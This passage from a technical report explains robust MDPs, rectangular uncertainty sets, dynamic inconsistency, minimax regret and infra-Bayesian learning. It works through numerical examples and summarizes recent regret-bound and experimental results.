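|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Run fast | 10 | 0.1 to 0.3 (breaks) |
| Working | Run slowly | 7 | 0.05 to 0.1 (breaks) |
| Broken | Repair | 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 (works again) |

The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

$$V(s)=\max_a\min_{P(\cdot|s,a)}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

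As with an ordinary MDP, a computer starts from a guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Suppose the current guess is 50 for a working machine and 30 for a broken one. A broken machine is worth less, so the worst case has the highest chance of a breakdown and the lowest chance of a successful repair:

- Run fast: $10+0.9\,(0.7\times50+0.3\times30)=49.6$
- Run slowly: $7+0.9\,(0.9\times50+0.1\times30)=50.2$
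- Repair: $0.9\,(0.2\times50+0.8\times30)=30.6$

The new values are 50.2 and 30.6. Each further backup shrinks the largest error by at least 10%, and the values converge to 53.0 and 34.1. The agent should run the machine slowly.

Running fast would guarantee only 50.9. But if every true probability lay in the middle of its range, running fast would be worth 69.7 and running slowly 60.2. The maximin agent runs slowly, so it gives up 9.5 in the middle case to gain 2.1 in the worst case.

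### Why the worst cases must be independent

The backup uses the worst probabilities for each action in each state separately, which is valid only if the uncertainty set contains every combination of these probabilities. Theorists describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent, nature. A set is sa-rectangular if nature can choose independently for every state-action pair, as with the machine. It is s-rectangular if nature can choose independently for every state, although the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked.

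Suppose an agent walks through two rooms. The first holds a prize of 1 with unknown probability $p$, and the second holds an equal prize with probability $1-p$. Without discounting, the expected total is 1 for every $p$. A robust backup chooses the worst $p$ separately for each room, setting $p=0$ in the first and $p=1$ in the second, so it computes a guaranteed value of 0 even though no environment in the set has that value.

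Grand-Clément proves that dynamic programming gives the right guaranteed value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) had likewise concluded that only the two kinds of rectangular set are generally compatible with dynamic programming. A designer can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular. The resulting guarantee is safe but can be far too pessimistic, as in the two rooms.

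Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes uses a map of $n$ towns. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature sets the probabilities of moving from each town to the others so as to minimize the agent's value. The probabilities of arriving at each town must also add up to 1, so nature's choice for one town constrains its choices for the rest. The value cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and nature can reach that bound only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst case therefore determines whether such a trip exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even when the set contains only two transition tables.

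### When the agent should toss a coin

Ordinary MDPs and robust MDPs with sa-rectangular sets always have a deterministic optimal policy, but an s-rectangular set can make randomizing necessary. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which leads to either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. The first action leads to the good state with probability $p$, and the second with probability $1-p$. After either state, the agent returns to the start.

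If $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that always takes the same action is not guaranteed to earn anything. An agent that tosses a fair coin reaches the good state half the time for every $p$, which is worth 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. The coin works because the two actions share one unknown number, like the bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. If each action had its own unknown probability, both would lead to the bad state in the worst case, and tossing a coin would not help. In another example with simple inputs, the best odds are uneven, and the agent should take one action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, or about 0.73.

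### Plans that look wrong later

A Bayes-optimal plan remains optimal as the agent updates its beliefs, but a maximin plan may not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the usual way to update a set of distributions is to drop those that gave the observation probability zero and condition the rest on it.

This example again uses Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. Somebody draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 100 dollars. If not, the agent bets on red or black and receives 100 dollars for being right. In advance, the best plan is to bet on black. That plan pays whenever the ball is black or yellow, so it has a guaranteed expected payoff of 66.7 dollars.

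Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. Depending on how many black balls there are, the probability of red is anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Black might be impossible, so betting on it guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin between red and black guarantees 50 dollars. The agent therefore abandons its plan and tosses the coin, although that policy guaranteed only 50 dollars when judged in advance. The agent could have predicted this change of mind, which is an example of dynamic inconsistency.

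One remedy is to use a rectangular set, which contains every combination of its probabilities for the first observation with its conditional probabilities for what follows. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) summarizes a 2003 result by Epstein and Schneider that maximin plans stay consistent if the set is rectangular. Robust dynamic programming needs the same kind of independence. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that a maximin agent becomes consistent if it replaces its set with the "rectangular hull", which adds the missing combinations.

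For the urn, the hull combines any probability of yellow from 0 to 2/3 with any probability from 1/3 to 1 that a ball is red if it is not yellow. An agent using the hull plans to toss the coin from the start and never changes its mind. But the hull includes a distribution under which every ball is red, so the agent no longer uses the one proportion it knew exactly, that 1/3 of the balls are red. Its guarantee falls from 66.7 dollars to 50.

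The other remedy is to commit to the original plan. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, model the decision as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie has to pick before the observation, the agent should keep the plan that was best in advance. If the bookie can pick after seeing the observation, the agent should update the set and choose again. On this view, the inconsistency comes from switching between the two games. The contents of the urn do not change after the draw, so the agent should stick to black. In a long problem, though, committing requires finding the best policy over whole histories, a computation that rectangularity was supposed to avoid.

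### Information that looks harmful

In the urn example, hearing "yellow" would have told the agent exactly what it wanted to know. Sometimes every possible observation leaves the agent with a wider range than before, which philosophers call dilation. The following example uses a slot machine, with numbers taken from an example in Grünwald and Halpern. The machine pays on exactly two thirds of pulls. A light comes on before some pulls, and the agent has no idea how often it comes on or how it relates to payment. The agent earns a dollar for correctly predicting whether the next pull will pay.

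Without seeing the light, the agent predicts payment and expects 66.7 cents. Once it sees whether the light is on or off, the probability of payment could be anything from 0 to 1, because the light might come on only before failures or only before payments. The most the agent can then guarantee is an expected 50 cents, by tossing a coin. If it expects to choose this way, it should pay up to 16.7 cents not to see the light.

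A Bayesian agent never has a reason to avoid free information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such information cannot lower the expected reward of an agent that updates a single prior and acts to maximize that reward. The Bayesian in this example has some belief about how the light relates to payment, however poorly founded, and that belief keeps the range from widening.

Both remedies also work here, with different drawbacks. If the agent commits to a policy in advance, it can choose one that ignores the light, so being able to see the light cannot reduce its guarantee. The rectangular hull contains every possible distribution, so an agent that uses it tosses a coin with or without the light. This agent no longer avoids information, but only because it has discarded the two-thirds figure.

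The harm comes from choosing again by maximin against the wider range, not from the range itself. Grünwald and Halpern consider dilation quite reasonable in an example by Walley, in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the second result may depend on the first in any way. Anyone who has seen the first toss does not know the chance of heads on the second.

### Maximin and minimax regret

The worst case that decides a maximin choice may be an environment where no policy earns much. Minimax regret instead judges a policy by how far it falls short of the best policy for the same environment. For a finite set $\mathcal M$ of MDPs, it selects the policy that attains

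$$\min_\pi\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\big(V^*_M-V^\pi_M\big)$$

Suppose there are only two possible machines. The bad one has all the unfavourable probabilities from the earlier ranges, and the good one has all the favourable ones.

| Policy | Value, bad machine | Value, good machine | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run slowly | 53.0 | 64.7 | 21.2 |
| Run fast | 50.9 | 85.9 | 2.1 |

Maximin selects slow running, which is 2.1 better than fast running on the bad machine and 21.2 worse on the good one. Of these two policies, minimax regret selects fast running.

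Regret is harder to compute because the benchmark changes with the environment. If all combinations within the ranges are possible, the largest regret from running fast is 9.4 rather than 2.1. It occurs when fast running breaks the machine often and slow running hardly ever does. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) proves that finding an environment where a policy exceeds a given regret limit is NP-hard, even for sa-rectangular sets. For models that give a range for each probability, robust dynamic programming can efficiently check whether a policy guarantees a fixed minimum reward, but not whether it stays within a regret limit.

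They use such a limit to decide how much choice a doctor can safely have. Their method recommends a menu of treatments in each state and certifies that any choices from the menus stay within the limit under every blood-pressure and cholesterol forecast in the set. In a simulation of about 32.0 million American adults with more than one admissible treatment for high blood pressure, they could certify alternatives for 93.6% at a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. When they built the menus from a single forecast, ignoring its uncertainty, the menus met the limit for only 0.2%.

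Minimizing regret does not eliminate dynamic inconsistency either. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) develops rectangularity conditions for regret and notes that a strong enough consistency requirement makes a regret-minimizing agent act like a Bayesian at every step after the first.

### Preparing a few policies

A single policy has to compromise between environments, but sometimes the agent will find out which environment it faces just before it starts. A rescue team, for instance, can inspect a disaster area on arrival, but it has to practise its procedures beforehand and cannot rehearse one for every possible pattern of blocked roads. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, ask which $k$ policies to prepare if somebody will reveal the true MDP and the agent can then use the best of the $k$. They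 minimize

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\;\min_{i\le k}\big(V^*_M-V^{\pi_i}_M\big)$$

With the two machines above, preparing one fast and one slow policy brings the regret to zero.

The problem is NP-hard even for $k=1$. Lutz and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a set of MDPs. The goal of the puzzle is to choose true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, and each condition becomes one MDP. A policy corresponds to one assignment of values, and it has zero regret only if that assignment satisfies every condition. Each MDP is easy to solve by itself, so the difficulty comes from finding one policy for all of them.

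Their exact algorithm, KAPS, searches over ways to group the MDPs and over policies for each group, discarding groups of candidates that cannot beat the best solution found so far. They first compared it with earlier methods for finding a single policy on 13 problems, with five minutes for each. KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 problems and came within 0.01 of it on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, while the only other exact method did so on three. On a taxi-routing problem, its largest regret was 12.5, compared with 21.3 for the best of the other methods.

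Adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition. On a small maze with uncertain holes, the best single policy had a regret of 1.00 and the best pair had none. A pair also eliminated regret in a power-management problem and reduced it substantially in the other problems. These results depend on the agent learning the true MDP before it acts. They also cover only policies that ignore history, because an agent with memory could infer which MDP it was in and change its behaviour, so one policy could do the job of several.

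### What a fixed set cannot learn

Unlike a prior, a set of possible environments has no weights for the data to shift. Suppose a bandit arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and it has done so on 900 of 1,000 pulls. This record is about $10^{763}$ times as likely under a success rate of 0.9 as under a rate of 0.1. But it is possible under both rates, so conditioning removes neither, and the agent's worst-case expected reward on the next pull is still 0.1. To learn, the agent also needs a rule for discarding environments that fit the data badly.

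Planning against a rectangular set gives the agent no reason to learn. In the example with the good and bad states, suppose the agent knows that $p$ is either 0 or 1. It can toss a coin once, see which action leads to the good state, and take that action from then on. This policy guarantees 4.29, close to the maximum of 4.74. If $p$ can also take any value in between, the best guarantee falls to 2.37, which the agent could get by tossing a coin every time. Grand-Clément shows that for convex s-rectangular sets, the guaranteed value is the same whether nature fixes the probabilities once or chooses new ones at every step.

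The policy that learns from its first result earns at least as much as constant coin-tossing for every $p$, and at $p=0.8$ it earns 3.06 against 2.37. Maximin still ranks the two policies as equal because it compares them only at $p=0.5$, where the actions are equally good and there is nothing to learn.

More generally, when the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, the maximin policy is also optimal for one particular environment in the set. The agent with the machine acts exactly like a Bayesian who is certain that the machine is the bad one. The designer's choice of set determines which environment the agent plans for, and the designer often has no better grounds for choosing a set than for choosing a prior.

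Small changes to the set can change the agent's decision. Suppose the designer changes only the highest possible breakdown rate for fast running. The agent runs the machine fast if that rate is 0.27 and slowly if it is 0.28. Making the set as large as possible also affects the decision. If every probability from 0 to 1 is possible, the worst machine breaks on the first day and never works again, so the agent runs it fast to collect 10 instead of 7.

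Data can narrow the choice of set. If a designer builds the set from observations by a method that captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the resulting policy earns at least its guaranteed value at least 95% of the time. Somebody still has to decide that 95% is enough, and the data do not narrow the range of possible probabilities for an action that nobody has tried.

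## Learning with hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

An agent that considers several uncertainty sets can learn which of them fit its environment, while one that plans against a single set has nothing to learn. Suppose one hypothesis is that the left arm of a slot machine has at least a 60% chance of paying on every pull, and another is that the right arm does. Each hypothesis describes only part of the machine. The first puts no limit on the right arm, and it allows the left arm's chance of paying to change from pull to pull, even in response to the agent's earlier choices, as long as it never falls below 60%.

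Partial hypotheses of this kind are the central idea of infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains that the theory is meant to analyse reinforcement learning when the environment may not be in the hypothesis class. Because a class of complete descriptions will almost certainly leave out the real world, the theory uses partial descriptions, which only have to include something true and useful about it.

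### Competing with a guarantee

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how the robot moves and how objects respond to it. People are harder to predict, and they may react to what the robot did earlier, so a hypothesis can give only a set of distributions for their behaviour.

A hypothesis $M$ assigns each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. In each round the agent picks an action $a$, and nature picks any distribution in $M(a)$. The agent then observes an outcome $o$ drawn from that distribution and receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. Nature's choice can change from round to round and depend on the whole history.

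The guaranteed value of an action, $f^M(a)$, is its expected reward under the worst distribution in $M(a)$. An agent that knew $M$ and nothing else could guarantee itself $\max_a f^M(a)$ per round. Appel and Kosoy take this as the benchmark and define the regret of a policy $\pi$ over $T$ rounds as

$$\text{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\models M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big)$$

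where $\theta\models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ always stays within the sets that $M$ allows. A good learner keeps this regret low for every hypothesis in its class, without being told which ones are true.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the left arm gives a reward 80% of the time, then "at least 60%" and "at least 75%" are both true, and an agent with low regret against both has to earn nearly 0.75 per pull. The hypothesis that anything can happen is true in every environment, but it guarantees no reward. Realizability is therefore a matter of degree. The more of the available reward some true hypothesis guarantees, the more the agent is sure to earn.

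Many theorists instead compare a learner with the best single action in hindsight, a more demanding benchmark. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is that the left arm pays at least half the time, and the right arm actually pays 90% of the time. An agent that always pulls the left arm has no regret by Appel and Kosoy's definition, although the right arm would have earned up to 0.4 more per pull. To make the agent look for that reward, the designer has to add a hypothesis that guarantees it.

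Appel and Kosoy chose the weaker benchmark because the stronger one can be unattainable. They cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best action in hindsight is exponential in the length of an episode. To see how this can happen, suppose each episode consists of 20 choices between two buttons, and one secret sequence earns a reward of 1 while every other sequence earns 0. The best policy in hindsight earns 1 per episode, but the agent has to search about a million sequences to find it. If the agent's hypothesis places no limits on the rewards, the guaranteed value is 0, and the agent has no regret against that value while it searches. Work on adversarial bandits shows that the stronger benchmark is achievable when there are few actions.

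### How hard a class is to learn

A learner with many partial hypotheses has to earn reward and gather evidence at the same time. Appel and Kosoy measure how far these aims conflict with a robust version of the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. Let $\overline M$ be the agent's current estimate of what each action does, with a single distribution for each action. The coefficient is

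$$\text{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_p\max_\mu\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[\max_{a'}f^M(a')-f^{\overline M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's random mix of actions, and $\mu$ assigns the hypotheses in the class $\mathcal H$ weights that add up to at most 1. The first expectation is the reward the agent would be missing if those hypotheses were true. The second measures how strongly the agent's observations would count against them. The coefficient is thus the most reward the agent could be missing without noticing, when it chooses $p$ to minimize this amount.

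$D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions. The arrow marks a one-sided version, which is zero whenever the estimate lies inside the set that the hypothesis allows, because an outcome that a hypothesis permits cannot refute it.

Suppose the agent estimates that each of two arms pays half the time, and its class contains two hypotheses: that the left arm pays at least 90% of the time, and that the right arm does. If the agent always pulls the left arm, it gets no evidence against the second hypothesis and could be missing $0.9-0.5=0.4$ per pull. If it picks an arm by coin toss each time, it gets evidence about both hypotheses. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the coin toss is the best mix of the two arms, and the coefficient is only 0.076.

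Appel and Kosoy's algorithm recomputes the best mix in every round. Its regret over $T$ rounds is at most about $2T$ times the coefficient, plus terms for errors in the estimates, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $T$ grows. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the estimation error terms grow more slowly than $T$, the class is learnable, with regret of order $T^q$ for some $q<1$. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm achieves regret of that form. The upper and lower bounds don't always match. When the coefficient is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, for instance, the best achievable regret could be anywhere from order $T^{1/2}$ to order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring the estimation error terms.

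The estimates come from a procedure that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis acts as a bettor with some money, and bets against the market's predictions when they fall outside its sets. A true hypothesis profits from these bets on average, but the total money is fixed, so the predictions cannot contradict it for long. An extra "pessimistic" bettor profits when the predictions overstate rewards. Without it, the market could predict a 90% success rate for an arm that succeeds 80% of the time, and a hypothesis of "at least 70%" would not bet against that prediction, because 90% is consistent with it.

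The starting amounts of money serve as a prior. Appel and Kosoy give half to the pessimistic bettor and divide nearly all the rest equally among the hypotheses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared error relative to any true hypothesis is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of hypotheses. For a thousand hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, this bound is 12.2, close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating.

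### Tabular problems

The same method covers robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Each "action" is then a complete policy for one episode, and each "outcome" is everything the agent sees during that episode. The agent does not know the uncertainty sets and has to learn them from the environment itself. Most earlier work on learning in robust MDPs instead trained the agent in a simulator at the centre of the uncertainty set. Over $T$ episodes, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order

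$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order $H^2(SAT^2)^{1/3}$, which grows with $T^{2/3}$. To halve the average regret per episode, the agent needs four times as many episodes under the new bound and eight times as many under the old one.

The new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is lower only in long runs. It also assumes, roughly, that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, which would remove one of the two factors of $H$ from the old bound. If we drop that factor and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With ten states and four actions, that is 40 million episodes.

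Appel and Kosoy do not claim that the algorithm is computationally efficient. In every episode it has to find the best random mix over all policies, judged against every weighting of the remaining hypotheses. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ in this setting. A fast algorithm exists for the related problem of learning a two-player game, but it needs to see the opponent's actions. Here nature takes the opponent's role, and the agent does not usually observe which distribution nature chose.

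### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a narrower problem. Each arm $x$ is a point in a ball, each outcome $y$ is a point in another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations

$$Cy+Bx+d=0$$

that the expected outcome has to satisfy. The agent does not know $B$, $C$ or $d$. An equation might, for example, fix the sum of two quantities for each arm and leave nature free to divide that sum between them. A technical condition requires the solutions of the equations to cut through the ball of outcomes and not merely graze it.

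The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that covers the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has seen so far. Each arm's score is the lowest value, over all outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty for outcomes unlike those in the ellipsoid. The penalty makes the agent optimistic, because it discounts bad outcomes of a kind not yet seen. The agent plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome falls clearly outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again.

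Each enlargement at least doubles a quantity that cannot grow very large, so the agent changes arms only about $\ln T$ times. It loses at most about $\sqrt T$ between changes, so its total regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can achieve a better rate, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and $\sqrt T$ is the best possible rate for them. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for a version that changed arms only at fixed intervals. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to $\sqrt T$.

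The agent may never learn all the equations. If nature uses only part of the freedom the true hypothesis allows, the agent cannot discover the rest, but it loses nothing by not knowing it.

To choose an arm, the agent maximizes a score that is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to rewrite the minimum as a maximum, which gives a quadratic problem whose number of constraints doesn't depend on the dimension of the balls. An existing algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time to any required accuracy.

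Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the flat-sided shape that the probability distributions over a finite set form), letting the arms fill a cube, or letting the coefficients $C$ depend on the arm. In all three cases even planning is hard, meaning that an agent that already knew the true hypothesis could not efficiently find the best arm. In the proof for the cube, each corner represents a way of dividing the points of a network into two groups, and the guaranteed reward rises with the number of links between the groups. A cube for $n$ points has only $2n$ faces but $2^n$ corners, and finding the division with the most links between the groups is a well-known NP-hard problem.

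Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Kosoy and Pathak construct a problem in which each arm is a group of $k$ points. After each choice, the agent sees a network and earns the fraction of pairs in its group that are linked. Under the true hypothesis, the members of one particular group are always all linked to one another. An agent that knew this hypothesis would simply choose that group. But the network can be the same in every round, and then an agent that has to learn can earn the full reward only by finding a fully linked group of $k$ points itself, which is another NP-hard problem.

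### Updating without abandoning the plan

The robust bandit algorithms compare one round or episode with another. In a longer problem, a maximin agent must also revise its credal set as observations arrive, and the usual way of revising it can make the agent abandon its own plan. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by attaching two numbers to each distribution.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the rule for the finite case. The agent's belief is a set of pairs $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale and $b$ is an offset. A pair gives a plan with reward $f$ the value

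$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b$$

and the agent picks the plan whose lowest value over the set is highest. At the start every pair can have $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$, which makes the set an ordinary credal set. When the agent makes an observation, it updates the set in three steps:

1. In each pair, it keeps the probabilities of the histories that fit the observation and drops the rest, without rescaling what remains.
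2. It works out what its plan would have earned in the histories it dropped, weighted by their probabilities, and adds this amount to the offset.
3. It shifts and rescales all the pairs by the same amounts, so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1.

In the urn example from the previous section, the agent receives 100 dollars if the ball is yellow or if it correctly bets on red or black. Betting on black is the best plan in advance, but once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the usual update makes it switch to choosing between red and black by coin toss.

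The table gives the infra-Bayesian values, in dollars, after the same news. Each column stands for one possible urn. The third step changes nothing in this example.

| | No black balls | 30 black balls | 60 black balls | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining probability | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | |
| Offset | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0 | |
| Bet on black | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Toss a coin | 83.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
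| Bet on red | 100.0 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The agent still bets on black, and each guarantee is the same as it was before the draw. The usual update goes wrong in the first column because it rescales the remaining probability to 1. A bet on black is then worth nothing if the urn has no black balls, and that urn becomes the worst case. The offset accounts for the fact that two thirds of the time that urn would have yielded a yellow ball and the agent would have won 100 dollars, so the urn was never bad for this plan.

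The agent thus gets the result of committing to its original plan, and unlike an agent with a rectangular hull, it keeps its knowledge that a third of the balls are red. But it has to keep track of what it would have earned if events had gone differently, so its choice after seeing that the ball is not yellow depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. If a yellow ball had paid nothing, every offset would be zero and the agent would bet on red.

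The offset makes no difference for a Bayesian agent. The agent has only one distribution, so the offset adds the same amount to every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. An infra-Bayesian agent can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty by averaging some hypotheses with prior weights and taking the worst case over others, which it leaves unweighted.

### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they call the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. It handles problems with a single state and finitely many outcomes. A set of pairs can be infinite, but only its corners can determine the worst case, so the agent stores and updates only those. When given a single pair containing a Bayesian agent's prior, it behaved identically to the Bayesian agent on four ordinary bandit problems.

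They then tested it on a bandit with two arms whose chances of giving a reward could change at every step. The chance was always between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst it could lose 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, while an agent that always pulled the first arm could lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of these combinations favoured the first arm. Aryal and colleagues note that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would also have picked the second arm. The result therefore shows that Bayesian choices depend on the prior, but it doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary prior would have done worse.

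The infra-Bayesian agent also learned nothing in this test. It would keep pulling the second arm even if the first paid more for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. The behavior also follows from giving the agent only one partial hypothesis. A class that included "the first arm pays at least 60% of the time" could lead a robust bandit learner to switch.

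In another experiment, the agent did learn. One of two arms paid 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. Safe worlds had only these payoffs. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm was a "trap arm" that also occasionally gave a reward of −1,000. The agent could stop pulling this arm at any time, so it is not a trap in the sense used elsewhere in this report. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid more, but it did not assign a probability to the world being risky and instead assumed the worst. The Bayesian agents also had a prior over whether the world was risky. "Greedy" agents always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

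| Worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65.0% |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
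| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0.0% |
| 1% risky | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% risky | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. These numbers fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap arm. If those were the settings, the agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in a typical safe world.

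We can also use these figures to calculate how wrong a prior must be to do this damage. The trap arm has an expected reward of $0.7-10=-9.3$ in a risky world and 0.7 in a safe one. An agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward should choose the arm worth 0.3 if it gives a risky world a probability above 4%. A Bayesian with a prior of 50% would therefore have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment included only priors of 1% and 99%.

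Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's action, as in the betting game against Omega. One box always holds 1 dollar, and a closed box holds 10 dollars if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was right more than 55% of the time, which is the best policy. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it succeeded by evaluating whole policies and needed no worst-case reasoning.

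Appel and Kosoy acknowledge that their regret bounds "remain linear" when regret is measured against an agent that knows the true environment. In the test with changing chances, for example, the first arm might always pay 70% of the time and the second 40%. The agent would keep pulling the second arm and lose an average of 0.3 per pull forever. By Appel and Kosoy's definition, the same behaviour would have zero regret, because the agent earns the 0.4 that its hypothesis guarantees.

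### How strong the guarantees are

The main doubt about the theory is whether low regret against every hypothesis ensures sensible behaviour in an environment that none of the hypotheses describes well. Regret is measured against a worst case, so when the environment is more favourable than the hypotheses led the agent to expect, the agent can miss some of the extra reward without incurring regret.

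Suppose action A always pays 0.1 and action B pays nothing. The agent also receives a bonus of 1 in some rounds, whichever action it takes. Each hypothesis in the agent's class gives a minimum probability $q$ for the bonus in every round. One policy takes B as long as the bonus has come in exactly every second round, starting with the first, and switches permanently to A once this pattern breaks. The policy is foolish, but its total regret is less than 0.25 under every hypothesis in the class. If $q$ is high, the bonus is unlikely to be absent often enough for the pattern to continue. If $q$ is low, the worst case does not include the pattern, because every two rounds of it give the agent a bonus of 1 while making it lose only 0.2.

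If the bonus does alternate, this agent takes the wrong action forever. It earns 0.5 per round when it could earn 0.6, but the only hypothesis consistent with the environment is $q=0$, which guarantees just 0.1. A Bayesian agent with low regret in every environment in its class can fail in the same way in an environment outside that class.

Partial hypotheses make the problem easier to repair because the designer does not have to describe the whole pattern. The designer only needs to add a true hypothesis that guarantees an average bonus of more than 0.4, because the agent's 0.5 per round would then fall short of the benchmark. One such hypothesis is that at least 45 bonuses arrive in every 100 rounds. But any hypothesis of this form needs a fixed period, and some environments violate every such hypothesis. If the bonus followed the doubling blocks from the earlier coin example, the stretches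 without a bonus would eventually exceed any period the designer had chosen.

The policy in this example is contrived. An algorithm that always follows the best policy for some plausible hypothesis would never take B, because no hypothesis in the class gives a reason to take it. This is a reason to expect good behaviour from particular algorithms, but the regret bound alone does not guarantee it. To get a strong guarantee from the bound, the designer needs a class rich enough to account for most of the good things that happen to the agent, but small enough for the agent to learn and compute with. Nobody has shown how to build such a class for an environment as complicated as the real world.

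Partial hypotheses do not solve the problem of traps either. An ordinary environment is a hypothesis whose credal sets each contain one distribution. A class of hypotheses can therefore include both worlds from the door example, in which case every agent still has linear regret in at least one of them.

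## Regret guarantees that need no prior

The robust learners in the previous section start from a list of hypotheses. Many other learning algorithms need only the general form of the environment, such as its number of states, and have regret bounds that hold for every environment of that form. Some of these bounds cover any fixed but unknown MDP, while others allow any sequence of rewards.

### Optimism in an unknown MDP

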